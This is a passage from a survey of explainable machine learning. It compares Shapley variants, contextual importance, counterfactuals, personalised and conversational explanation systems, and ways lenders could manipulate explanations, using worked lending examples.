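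Heskes and colleagues compared the methods using daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on the season, while causal values credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues connect this with a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. The season helps to determine what is normal, much as a comparison group does.

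Because the asymmetric average can be fragile, they prefer it only where causes follow a clear order in time. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes", and all combinations are equally common. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of a quarter. If the analyst declares that one input comes before the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the earlier input and a half for the later one, even if the earlier input has no effect on the later one, while causal Shapley values do not change.

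The analyst supplies a partial causal order of the inputs, such as season before weather. For causal Shapley values, the analyst must also state whether the inputs within each group vary together because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The package *shapr* (2025) accepts both kinds of information. Estimating causal Shapley values takes more computation than estimating marginal SHAP values, and Heskes and colleagues had to assume that their inputs followed a bell-shaped distribution.

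The added knowledge is about the world, and it may not suit every reader. An applicant planning her career might like to know that her frequent job changes have kept her income down. But an American lender could not give this as a reason for refusal, because its model does not score years in the job. Heskes and colleagues report an argument by Janzing and co-authors that supports the lender's use of marginal values to explain the algorithm. Changing one number on the form does not change the others, whatever would happen in the applicant's life. Heskes and colleagues expect people to find causal values more natural, but acknowledge that user studies have not yet confirmed this.

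### Avoiding unrealistic inputs

Some methods deal with impossible combinations of inputs without requiring causal knowledge. *CHILLI* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) changes how LIME creates and weights its altered cases. An analyst can define distance separately for each input, so that 23:00 and midnight count as close. The method creates each altered case by moving the case being explained part of the way towards a real case from the training data, usually a similar one. This keeps ages positive and makes odd combinations less likely, though a point between two real people can still describe someone who could not exist. Anwar and colleagues call the method "context-aware", but they mean the context of the data, and the explanation does not depend on who wants it.

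Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid altered cases altogether. They collect outputs that the model has already produced and fit

C(x) ≈ F(Σ f_j(x_j) + G),

where C(x) is the model's output, G is the best guess before anything is known about the case, and f_j(x_j) is how much the value of input j should change that guess. F turns the total into a probability when the model classifies things. During fitting they hide inputs at random, so the sum has to give a reasonable estimate from whatever inputs remain.

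Rawal and colleagues explain that Rule of Thumb measures how informative it is to know a value, while SHAP measures what happens on average when the value changes. For one patient aged 30, a diabetes model predicted a risk of 23.5%. Age lowered the prediction according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP. Because it measures informativeness, Rule of Thumb can assign importance to an input that the model ignores, as conditional SHAP can. It also gives an income of 40 the same importance for every applicant in the dataset, however long each has been in the job, because f_j depends on one input alone.

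### Contextual Importance and Utility

A method called Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which Kary Främling introduced in 1996, does the opposite and makes the importance of an input depend on the other inputs. The analyst holds the others at the applicant's values, moves one input through its whole range, and records the lowest and highest outputs, cmin and cmax. She also needs absmin and absmax, the lowest and highest outputs the model can give for any case. The two measures are

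CI = (cmax − cmin) ÷ (absmax − absmin)

CU = (f(x) − cmin) ÷ (cmax − cmin).

Contextual importance (CI) is the share of the model's full output range that changing this input could cover for this applicant. Contextual utility (CU) is how favourable her current value for the input is, from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

If income ranges from 0 to 100 and years in the job from 0 to 20, the rival lender's scores can range from 0 to 200.

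| Applicant | Input | Possible scores | Importance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, 2 years | Income | 0 to 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | Years in job | 0 to 80 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Income 40, 10 years | Income | 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | Years in job | 0 to 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both applicants earn 40, but income is five times as important for the one with 10 years in the job. In the method's name, "contextual" refers only to the values of the other inputs, so a regulator and an applicant who ask about the same case get the same numbers.

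CIU has an advantage over a single contribution value. When an applicant's income equals the group's average, SHAP gives income a contribution of zero in any model that is a weighted sum, and the applicant could easily conclude that income does not matter. CIU would report high importance and middling utility.

The analyst also has to choose the ranges. If the analyst caps the income range at 50, the importance of years in the job for our applicant and the utility of her income both rise from 0.4 to 0.8. An analyst who knew the applicant could set the ranges to what she might realistically achieve, and the numbers would then depend on her circumstances as well as on the model.

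### Explainers who prefer one answer

An analyst can use any of these settings to fit an explanation to the person asking, but a lender can also use them to protect itself. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, such as developers looking for a fault in their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, whereas in an adversarial one, a bank that has refused a customer would prefer an explanation that she cannot use against it.

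If the first lender does not want to draw attention to income, it can, without lying, compare our applicant with all current applicants and put years in the job first. It could also remove an input from the explanation entirely by choosing a group whose members all share her value for it, because marginal SHAP then gives that input exactly zero. A lender whose model takes off points for certain postcodes could compare each applicant only with others in the same postcode, and postcodes would never appear in an explanation. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups of people, where comparing someone with her own group instead of with everyone moves almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

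The bank can choose more than the comparison group. It can also choose among counterfactuals, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person in a set of German credit records. The bank can choose between models too. On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a case on which they agreed. Because marginal SHAP and LIME query the model about unrealistic cases, a dishonest provider can manipulate the explanations by changing how the model treats those cases, without changing its decisions about real people.

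Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal duties of transparency in adversarial contexts. They argue that an examiner cannot show that an explanation is wrong, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Even to check that an explanation matches the model, she needs to be able to query the model. If she can do that, she would do better to ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women.

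This is good advice for an examiner with time, data and access. It is less helpful to a refused applicant, who usually has none of these and may have a legal right to reasons. The claim that no explanation is correct also goes too far once someone has fixed the question. For a given model, comparison group and rule for replacing absent inputs, the Shapley values are unique, and anyone with access can check them. The lender can influence the explanation mostly by choosing the question, so the most useful safeguards take that choice away from the lender or reveal how the lender made it.

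The applicant could choose the comparison group herself, as Merrick and Taly recommend, perhaps from a short list approved by a regulator. Woźnica and colleagues would have auditors specify the data, and consider the training data a good default. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, by contrast, the lender can choose between two groups. A lender could also publish its settings before it makes any decisions and use them for everyone. That would prevent it from choosing a convenient answer case by case, but would also remove some of the tailoring that made the settings attractive.

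Another safeguard is to report results for several reasonable comparison groups. In the first table, income ranks first for two of the three groups and years in the job ranks first for the other. A lender that had to show all three results could not present years in the job as the only serious reason.

Specifying the data is not enough if the lender supplies it. Woźnica and colleagues altered a set of heart disease records so that every variable kept almost the same distribution. The alteration removed a steady upward trend from a chart of the model's average output against one input. An auditor given only the altered file would have had little reason to suspect it. She needs her own comparison data or a way to verify the lender's. She should also test the model on real cases, where the lender cannot disguise the model's behaviour without changing its decisions.

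Choosing between models is harder to police. A lender may have several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations look best. Bordt and colleagues point out that even an examiner with the source code and training data would struggle to argue that the lender should have chosen a different model.

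## Adding the user's knowledge and choosing between explanations

An analyst needs to know only the reader's question to choose a comparison group or a causal order. Some researchers also use facts about the reader, such as which inputs she understands and what she would rather change. Without looking inside the model, the software can use these facts while it searches for an explanation, or someone can use them afterwards to decide which finished explanation to show and how much of it.

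### Penalising unfamiliar inputs

Many methods find an explanation by minimising a penalty, such as a counterfactual's distance from the case or a surrogate's errors. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, add a second term for what the user knows:

e* = the e that minimises agg(penalty(e), incompatibility(e, E)).

Here e is a candidate explanation, E is the user's knowledge, and agg is a rule for combining the two terms, such as a weighted sum. In their method KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation), E is a list of inputs the user is familiar with. KICE looks for the altered case e that gets a different decision at the lowest cost:

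cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ ‖x − e‖²_Ē.

The first term is the squared distance between e and the original case x over all inputs. The second covers only Ē, the inputs missing from the user's list, so a change to one of those counts 1 + λ times as much as an equal change to a listed input. The program samples altered cases from a small region around x, submits them to the model, and widens the region until the model gives one of them a different decision. The region is narrower along the inputs in Ē.

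Jeyasothy and colleagues imagine a patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual might involve lowering his blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre and increasing his carbohydrates by 50 grams. He knows more about exercise and weight, so KICE should produce one that involves running for 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kilograms.

The first lender's applicant, with an income of 40, debts of 15 and 2 years in the job, scores 9 and needs 20. Suppose she knows that lenders look at income and debt but has never heard that they count time in the job. If a thousand in income, a thousand of debt and a year all count as equal distances, the cheapest changes are:

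| λ | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +4.2 |
| 3 | +2.4 | −4.9 | +2.4 |
| Very large | +4.4 | −8.8 | 0 |

Banning changes to unfamiliar inputs would leave some people without an explanation. In tests on breast cancer records, 11% of cases had no counterfactual that changed only familiar inputs. For the others, KICE reduced the average squared change in unfamiliar inputs from 7.27 to 1.25, while the total squared distance rose only from 8.82 to 10.74.

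KICE also had the lowest combined cost on all three datasets, as expected, since it minimises that cost. The tests involved no real users. Instead, Jeyasothy and colleagues fitted a shallow decision tree to the data and treated the inputs it used as the user's knowledge. They intend users to set λ, but in the tests they picked values that gave interesting results. In *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (2023), they apply the same idea to surrogate models.

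They also consider the opposite aim, an explanation that complements the user's knowledge. The penalty then applies to familiar inputs. With a large enough penalty, the program would tell our applicant to wait 5.5 years. She could not act on that soon, but she would learn that the lender considers how long applicants have been in their jobs. Someone has to decide beforehand whether she needs an explanation in familiar terms or one that gives her new information.

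### Sufficient and necessary factors

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) presents LENS, a procedure for which the user supplies a model f, a set of factors C, a distribution of cases D and an order of preference. A factor c is a yes-or-no condition, such as "has 5 years in the job". The distribution D, called the context, usually mixes the applicant's input values with other people's. The order of preference can put easier changes before harder ones, or reflect one person's particular tastes.

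For an outcome y and cases z drawn from D, the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are

PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1)

PN(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the outcome. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases with the outcome that meet the condition. LENS keeps a factor if its PS reaches a threshold τ and no factor preferred over it does. It then reports the share of cases with the outcome that the remaining factors together cover.

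The rival lender approves anyone whose income × years in job ÷ 10 is at least 20. Suppose D gives equal weight to the six cases that pair an income of 40, 60 or 100 with 2 or 5 years in the job. The lender approves four of them.

| Factor | Sufficiency for approval | Necessity for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years in the job | 1 | 0.75 |
| Income of 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income of 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

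When τ is 0.9 and the only preference is for leaving out unnecessary conditions, LENS reports the top two factors, which together cover every approval. If the applicant would much rather earn more than wait and ranks the factors accordingly, LENS reports only the income of 100. Given SHAP values instead, she would have to work out for herself which changes are enough.

Specifying preferences is harder than this example suggests. Watson and colleagues use causal knowledge to find changes that might reverse an unfavourable credit prediction for a 23-year-old man. Their list includes turning 24, at a cost of 0.07, and becoming female, at a cost of 1, the same as moving to a highly skilled job. These costs are distances in the data, which have little to do with what he could or would do. Watson and colleagues also set τ to zero for this case, so a change could make the list even if it seldom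 worked.

LENS checks every combination of inputs, so it needs a short list of them. For spam emails, Watson and colleagues used about ten parts of the email, such as the sender and the subject line, instead of individual words. They think little is lost by this, because people struggle with explanations that cite many causes.

The user may also have to choose between sufficiency and necessity. An applicant looking for a route to approval needs a sufficient change, while an auditor asking whether the lender ever approves people without a certain qualification needs to know whether that qualification is necessary. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scores the three features that a language model cites in explaining its own output on both measures. The average correlation between the sufficiency and necessity rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, for recommending an advisor,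 and 0.38 to 0.87 for monitoring prompts.

### Greying out irrelevant words

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, keep the original explanation but change how much of it stands out. They draw on the psychological finding that people rarely list every cause when they explain something, and instead pick the ones that suit the listener. Their system asks people which inputs matter in a small sample of cases, and uses the answers to train a "belief prediction model", which predicts what a reader would consider relevant in a new explanation. The system greys out the rest, because removing it would lose information about how the model being explained works.

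Lai and colleagues tested this on film reviews. LIME highlighted the ten words that most affected a model's prediction of whether each review was positive, and participants then judged the review themselves. The model classified 85.2% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers chose 20 reviews, half of which it had misclassified, to see whether people would follow the model when it was wrong.

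The first study had 118 participants. One group prepared by agreeing or disagreeing with LIME's highlights on ten other reviews, another prepared by listing words they considered important, and a control group saw ordinary LIME explanations. Compared with the control group, both groups with selective explanations rated the AI as more useful and found the task more demanding, but neither was significantly more accurate. The people who listed their own words tended to do worst. They supplied only 11 different words on average, mostly positive, compared with 52 from the people who critiqued LIME, and their explanations often greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like".

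In the second study, 161 new participants gave no input, and the system used the majority view of the earlier critics instead. On randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced agreement with the model's wrong predictions from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the original 20 reviews there was again no significant gain, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the sample, in which two reviews attracted a large share of the mistakes.

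The random sample is the better evidence, but it doesn't show that personalisation helps, because everyone in that group had the same words greyed out. Hardly anyone thinks that "this" or "movie" reveals a reviewer's opinion, so the system may only have removed uninformative words. In the first study, where each person had a personal selection, accuracy did not improve.

The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use, where the model makes fewer mistakes. If the model were right 85.2% of the time and people responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the random sample, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the study did not test whether selective explanations are better than none.

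### Rewriting a film recommendation

*ConEX* (Khaled and Ehab, 2024) automatically rewrites the output of an ordinary post-hoc explainer. It stores facts about the subject, the user and the user's situation in a "context model". A "mediator" component fetches the relevant facts, and an "adaptor" component uses them to cut, reorder and extend the explanation.

Their prototype recommends films and explains its choices with LIME-RS, a version of LIME that gives each genre a weight. It recommended *Lethal Weapon 4* to a man, User 1004. The database lists the film as comedy, crime, action and drama, but LIME-RS gave the highest weight, 0.737, to film noir.

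The adaptor discards genres that the film does not belong to, then crime, which has a negative weight (−0.382). This leaves comedy at 0.322, action at 0.312 and drama at 0.062. It then adds to each genre's weight the share of the user's top-rated films that belong to that genre, which is 0.41 for comedy and 0.50 for action. Action now scores 0.81 and comedy 0.73, so user 1004 reads that the system recommended the film because it is an action film, like 50% of the films he rated highly. He may also read that it features Mary Ellen Trainor, who appears in 5% of those films. In the most elaborate version, a language model turns this information into a paragraph suited to his mood, who he is with and the time of day.

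Dropping film noir is reasonable, because the film is not a film noir and so cannot have been recommended for being one. The other changes are harder to defend. According to LIME-RS, crime counted against the film more than comedy counted for it, but the user never learns this. A regression weight and a share of favourite films measure different things, so it is unclear what their sum means. The recommender's inputs did not include actors, so the system did not recommend the film because of Trainor, though Trainor may be a reason to watch it.

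Khaled and Ehab argue that leaving out irrelevant information or adding outside facts "should not be perceived as misleading". That is fair for advice on what to watch, but they present their text as giving the reason for the recommendation. LIME-RS was already an unreliable source for that reason, since it recovered only 42.9% of the recommended films.

In a survey, 136 people compared three versions of the explanation for each of three films. The version closest to LIME-RS came last on all six aspects of trust. The version that used viewing history did best on integrity, transparency and overall trustworthiness, and the language model's paragraph did best on competence, benevolence and willingness to use it again. Respondents had no way to check any version against the recommender, so their answers show which explanations people like but give little evidence of which are accurate.

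### Choosing a method by argument

A system can also use facts about the user to choose between methods. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) does this with formal argumentation, in which a program receives a list of arguments and of which ones attack which. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat its attackers.

In their example, an estate agency's model values a house at less than the owner expected, and she wants to know why. The agency can use LIME or a counterfactual, and it has five rules:

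- r1: use a method if its explanations are short.
- r2: do not use a method that is expensive to compute.
- r3: use a method if it is trustworthy.
- r4: a stable method is trustworthy.
- r5: a method that an adversary can fool is not trustworthy.

The agency ranks r2 above r1, r3 above r2, and r5 above r4. Both methods give short explanations, but LIME is unstable and an adversary can fool it.

In the published solution, r5 defeats r3 for LIME. Only r3 outranked r2, so r2 defeats r1, and the program concludes that the agency should not use LIME. By a similar process, it accepts the counterfactual, which might be that the owner's house would have reached her price with another balcony.

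The facts printed in the paper lead to the opposite choice. They state that LIME takes little computation and that counterfactuals do not. Rule r2 therefore does not apply to LIME, and r1 recommends it. For the counterfactual, r2 applies and defeats r1, and r3 cannot restore the recommendation because no fact describes counterfactuals as stable. Swapping the two facts about computation restores the published answer.

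This mistake partly supports Methnani and colleagues' case for written rules, because a reader can find it by following the steps. A bigger problem is that none of the rules mentions the owner's question. Methnani and colleagues rightly defend the counterfactual as the better answer to why her house fell short of a certain price, but the program would have chosen it whatever she had asked. It also uses the agency's ranking, which puts saving computation ahead of the short explanation that the owner needs. Methnani and colleagues have not tested the system on users, and say that such a test is a necessary next step.

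### How practitioners settle disagreements

Data scientists usually choose between explanation methods without any formal system. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use them at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees cared most about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, the simplest of which is

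feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k.

Two explanations that share three of their top five inputs score 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts an input only if it has the same position in both lists.

They compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 14 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more on photographs divided into patches, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

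Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, but someone still has to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half of them from the interviews. They most often justified their choices by a method's theory or publication date (33%) or by how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Another 23% thought that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. None of these reasons concerns who will read the explanation or what it is for, although the exercise did not specify a reader.

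Of the 14 participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no clear way of choosing, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Showing users several explanations would avoid having to choose one. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) considers explanations that complement one another. It argues that disclosing each method's limits may not be enough, because this helps only users who can understand and apply such details. But Methnani and colleagues warn that combining incompatible methods can also mislead people.

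### Where the user profile comes from

All the proposals that tailor explanations need a profile of the user, and most of the tests used an invented one.

| Proposal | What it needs to know | Source of the profile in the tests or examples |
|---|---|---|
| KICE | Familiar inputs | A decision tree fitted to the data |
| LENS | Factors, preferences and comparison cases | The researchers |
| Selective explanations | Words the reader considers relevant | Participants, or a majority of earlier ones |
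| ConEX | Tastes, situation and preferred format | Past ratings for tastes, random values for the rest |
| Argumentation | Needs and values | Assumed to be known and accurate |

*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences*, which adapts rules to a user's expertise, also assumes that someone provides the preferences.

A company could start by estimating the user's knowledge from their role. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts people into developers, operators, validators and subjects, and gives each group a typical level of knowledge. It lists subjects, such as patients and customers, as low in both domain and technical knowledge. If a lender built KICE profiles from that list, it would treat an accountant who applied for a loan as someone who knew little about debt. Dhar and colleagues warn against relying on job titles and point out that one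 person can have several roles.

Asking people directly is better but can still go wrong, as the greyed-out "best" and "like" show. Lai and colleagues' participants could at least see the grey words, whereas a reader who sees only the final explanation from KICE or ConEX has no sign that the profile behind it is wrong. Even a correct profile goes out of date, sometimes as soon as the user learns something from the explanation. Methnani and colleagues expect to need continual updates but have not worked out how to make them, though conversation with the user could supply a good deal of information.

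### Confirming what people already believe

Even an accurate profile can do harm if the software uses it to avoid surprising the reader. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. But a data scientist needs to find out whether the model treats bankruptcy sensibly, and she cannot do that by picking the explanation in which it does.

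A doctor who rejected every explanation that contradicted medical knowledge would have rejected the one that revealed the problem with the pneumonia model, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Jeyasothy and colleagues suggest that the incompatibility term could measure how far an explanation departs from an expert's understanding of her field. With a large λ, the program would then reject, without her knowing, explanations that contradict that understanding.

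The tested version of KICE is less dangerous because it favours inputs the user knows about, regardless of what she believes about their effects. Its answers are also true of the model, within limits, because the program has run the altered case through the model and confirmed that the decision changes. ConEX has no comparable safeguard. Its adaptor checks the explanation against facts about films, but never checks the final reason against the recommender.

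A true answer can still leave out something the user needs. With a very large λ, KICE produces an explanation in which our applicant raises her income to 44.4 and cuts her debts to 6.2, which would bring her score to exactly 20. But changing employers to get the extra income would reset her time in the job, and the lender would refuse her again. The explanation left out time in the job because she did not know that it mattered.

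Showing her the ordinary counterfactual next to the fitted one would have warned her. Lai and colleagues similarly recommend leaving the original explanation intact and only adding highlights where faithfulness is critical. Khaled and Ehab's prototype already logs the explainer's original output for developers, and users could have access to it too.

For developers looking for faults, Lai and colleagues suggest reversing the selection to highlight whatever the reader would find abnormal. A doctor checking the pneumonia model would then see asthma first. Lai and colleagues have not tested this version, so we don't know whether people shown a surprising reason would investigate it or explain it away, as Kaur and colleagues' participant did with the jump at age 38.

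## Adding context through conversation

A conversation can collect facts about the user as they become relevant, so nobody has to write down her whole profile in advance.

Suppose the first lender's refused applicant, who has an income of 40, debts of 15 and 2 years in the job, asks a program why the lender refused her. Her question doesn't specify a comparison, so the program compares her with the average applicant and gives income as the main reason. She objects that a colleague with an income of 50, debts of 7 and the same 2 years in the job got a loan. The program then compares her with the colleague, and debt becomes the main reason, contributing −8 against −5 for income and 0 for years in the job. She adds that she needs the money soon and that her employer will pay her at most 44, which gives the program the limits it needs for a recourse search.

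She supplied the comparison, the purpose and the limits herself, although she has never heard of a comparison group. The program only queried the lender's model.

### From a question to an operation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe an early system of this kind in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. TalkToModel runs LIME and SHAP inside a conversation about any classifier of tabular data, although Watson thought a personalised exchange was impossible with such methods.

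In their sample exchange, the user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. A language model translates this into a short program that selects the patients over 30, gets the predictions, adds 10 to BMI and gets the predictions again. The share with predicted diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user then asks how important BMI is for this group, and learns that its average rank is 2.86 out of eight inputs. Next she asks which two inputs matter more "for these people". The system has an operation that looks up the last group mentioned, so it keeps to patients over 30 and names glucose and a score for family history. Finally, she asks which patients the model gets wrong, and the system returns rules that identify them. One rule covers 53 patients, of whom the model misclassifies 62.3%.

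She began with a hypothetical change and ended by looking for the model's weak spots, which she may not have planned. For the first answer, the system added 10 to one number and left the others unchanged, so 69.9% is not a forecast of what would happen if these patients gained weight.

The language model chooses from a fixed set of operations, and the software blocks any output that breaks the grammar of the small programming language. Ordinary code runs the operations and puts the results into prewritten sentences, so the language model never writes the answers. To adapt to a new dataset, the system generates 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with their translations and trains the language model on them.

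Translation was the weak point. The best model's translation exactly matched the correct one for 63.5% of test questions about credit, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. For questions that combined operations in ways missing from its training examples, it matched between 24% and 51%. Slack and colleagues call this a high degree of accuracy. An exact match is a strict standard, since different translations can produce the same answer. But if a wrong translation still runs, the user gets a fluent answer to a different question.

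TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. It runs Kernel SHAP and LIME with four neighbourhood widths, adds small random amounts to the inputs that each ranks highest, and keeps the method whose top inputs move the prediction most. If the scores are very close, it picks the more stable explanation. The user's question doesn't affect this choice unless she names a method. The test also favours methods that answer questions about how small changes in the inputs would affect the prediction. If an applicant asks why she scored below average, SHAP correctly gives zero to an input at its average value. A small change in that input would still move her score, so SHAP would do worse on the test.

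### Finding answers with TalkToModel

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool, in a study of 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with one tool and five similar questions with the other, in random order.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
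|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

If an unanswered question counts as wrong, health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Nearly half of their mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top inputs for one patient, which took several steps in the right menus to answer. In the health worker group, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine learning group. One person in the machine learning group would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

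This study is good evidence that people find answers faster by asking for them, but weak evidence about context, because the researchers supplied the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Participants didn't have to work out what they needed to know, and none of them used an answer to treat a patient.

TalkToModel also covers a limited range of questions. Slack and colleagues checked it against a published list of 31 typical questions about AI systems, and it could express 30 of them. But they had left out questions about the social setting, such as what happened when other people used the model. The fraud analysts wanted information of that kind, about how the highlighted inputs related to their team's past decisions. A conversation can reveal that someone needs such information, but the system has to get it from a source other than the model.

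### Misreadings that survive a correct answer

A user can get a correct answer to a follow-up question and still misunderstand the first explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations of one refusal: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

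The interviewers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to be approved. No single explanation answers all four questions, but people rarely noticed this. Four of the nine thought a negative SHAP contribution meant the applicant should increase that input. That is wrong for model B in the earlier table, where income contributed −14 but a small raise would have lowered the applicant's score. Seven assumed the inputs changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine ranked inputs by the shape of their ICE curves.

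Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software design. A leaky explanation hides how it was produced, which readers need to know to judge what follows from it. They fill the gap with a guess without realising it.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. Participants tended to pick a favourite and treat any agreement from the others as confirmation. A chatbot that picked the right explanation for each question, much as TalkToModel does, also left many misreadings uncorrected. After reading a SHAP explanation, one participant still thought the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones, because the chatbot had never corrected this mistake.

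Some of these answers are more reasonable than Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. Contextual Importance and Utility measures an input's importance by how much the output changes as that input varies across its range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest points of an ICE curve. A participant who ranked inputs by their curves was therefore close to using a published measure. The interviewers meant "impact" in SHAP's sense, but their question did not make that clear.

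### Explaining the limits of an explanation

The Explanation Navigator adds a correction before each new explanation. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user is trying to find out.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it tells her why not.
4. It shows her an explanation that can, and explains why this one is suitable.

If a user looking at an ICE curve asks which input matters most, the system explains that the curve varies one input at a time and so does not rank them. It then shows a SHAP chart next to the curve. For the second step, the system relies on the researchers' notes on each method's purpose, workings and limits. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the question, picks a tool and words the reply, while ordinary code calculates every number and draws every chart.

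Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group had only the chart and a short note about it, another had a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last had the full system. Participants practised on two applicants and then, without the chatbot, answered ten questions about two new ones. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

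| Questions | Chart only | Limits explained | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: chart contains the answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP: cannot tell | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE: cannot tell | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without help, people recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions that a SHAP chart could not answer. The full system more than doubled that share for SHAP and almost quadrupled the equivalent share for ICE. People also did better on the questions that the chart did answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. Xuan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 76.0% for SHAP with the full system, but the figures above give about 72%. The improvement over the chart alone is about 27 points either way.

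The comparison with the chart-only group somewhat overstates how much the chatbots helped. Before using one, people read that their goal was to identify what the explanation could and could not provide, and they saw sample questions close to those in the test. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. Both chatbot groups had the same coaching, so the gap between them (16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE) is better evidence that a second explanation helps people see the limits of the first. No online group got the second explanation without the correction, so the only evidence against simply giving people the right explanation comes from the nine interviews.

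The language model, though much newer than TalkToModel's, picked a suitable tool for only 83 of 100 sampled questions. The study measured whether people understood an explanation, but not whether it helped them get a higher credit limit.

### Generating many candidate explanations

Both chatbots run a few established methods. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, instead uses language models to write many explanations, arguing that any single one will fail when the population changes.

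Let f_W be the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, and f_E the simpler model that an explanation implies. On the original population P, their average losses differ by at most ε₀. Suppose there is a group of cases A for which the explanation is worse by at least δ on average. Now mix extra cases from A into the population so that they make up a share λ of the new one, P̃, and the rest still follows P. Li's theorem is that

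L(f_E, P̃) − L(f_W, P̃) ≥ λδ − ε₀.

The result holds because the extra cases contribute at least λδ to the gap, and the explanation's advantage on the remaining cases is at most ε₀.

One example is the lender that scores people on income alone, giving x² points for an income of x tens of thousands. The linear explanation 8x − 16 is exact at an income of 40,000 and 36 points too low at 100,000. Here f_W is the lender's own formula, and the loss is the error in points. If 99% of applicants earn 40,000 and 1% earn 100,000, the explanation's average error is 0.36 points. Suppose the lender then runs an advertising campaign and keeps the same formula, but a tenth of its applicants are now new ones who earn 100,000, while the rest are as before. The average error rises to 3.9 points, and the theorem guarantees that it is at least 3.24.

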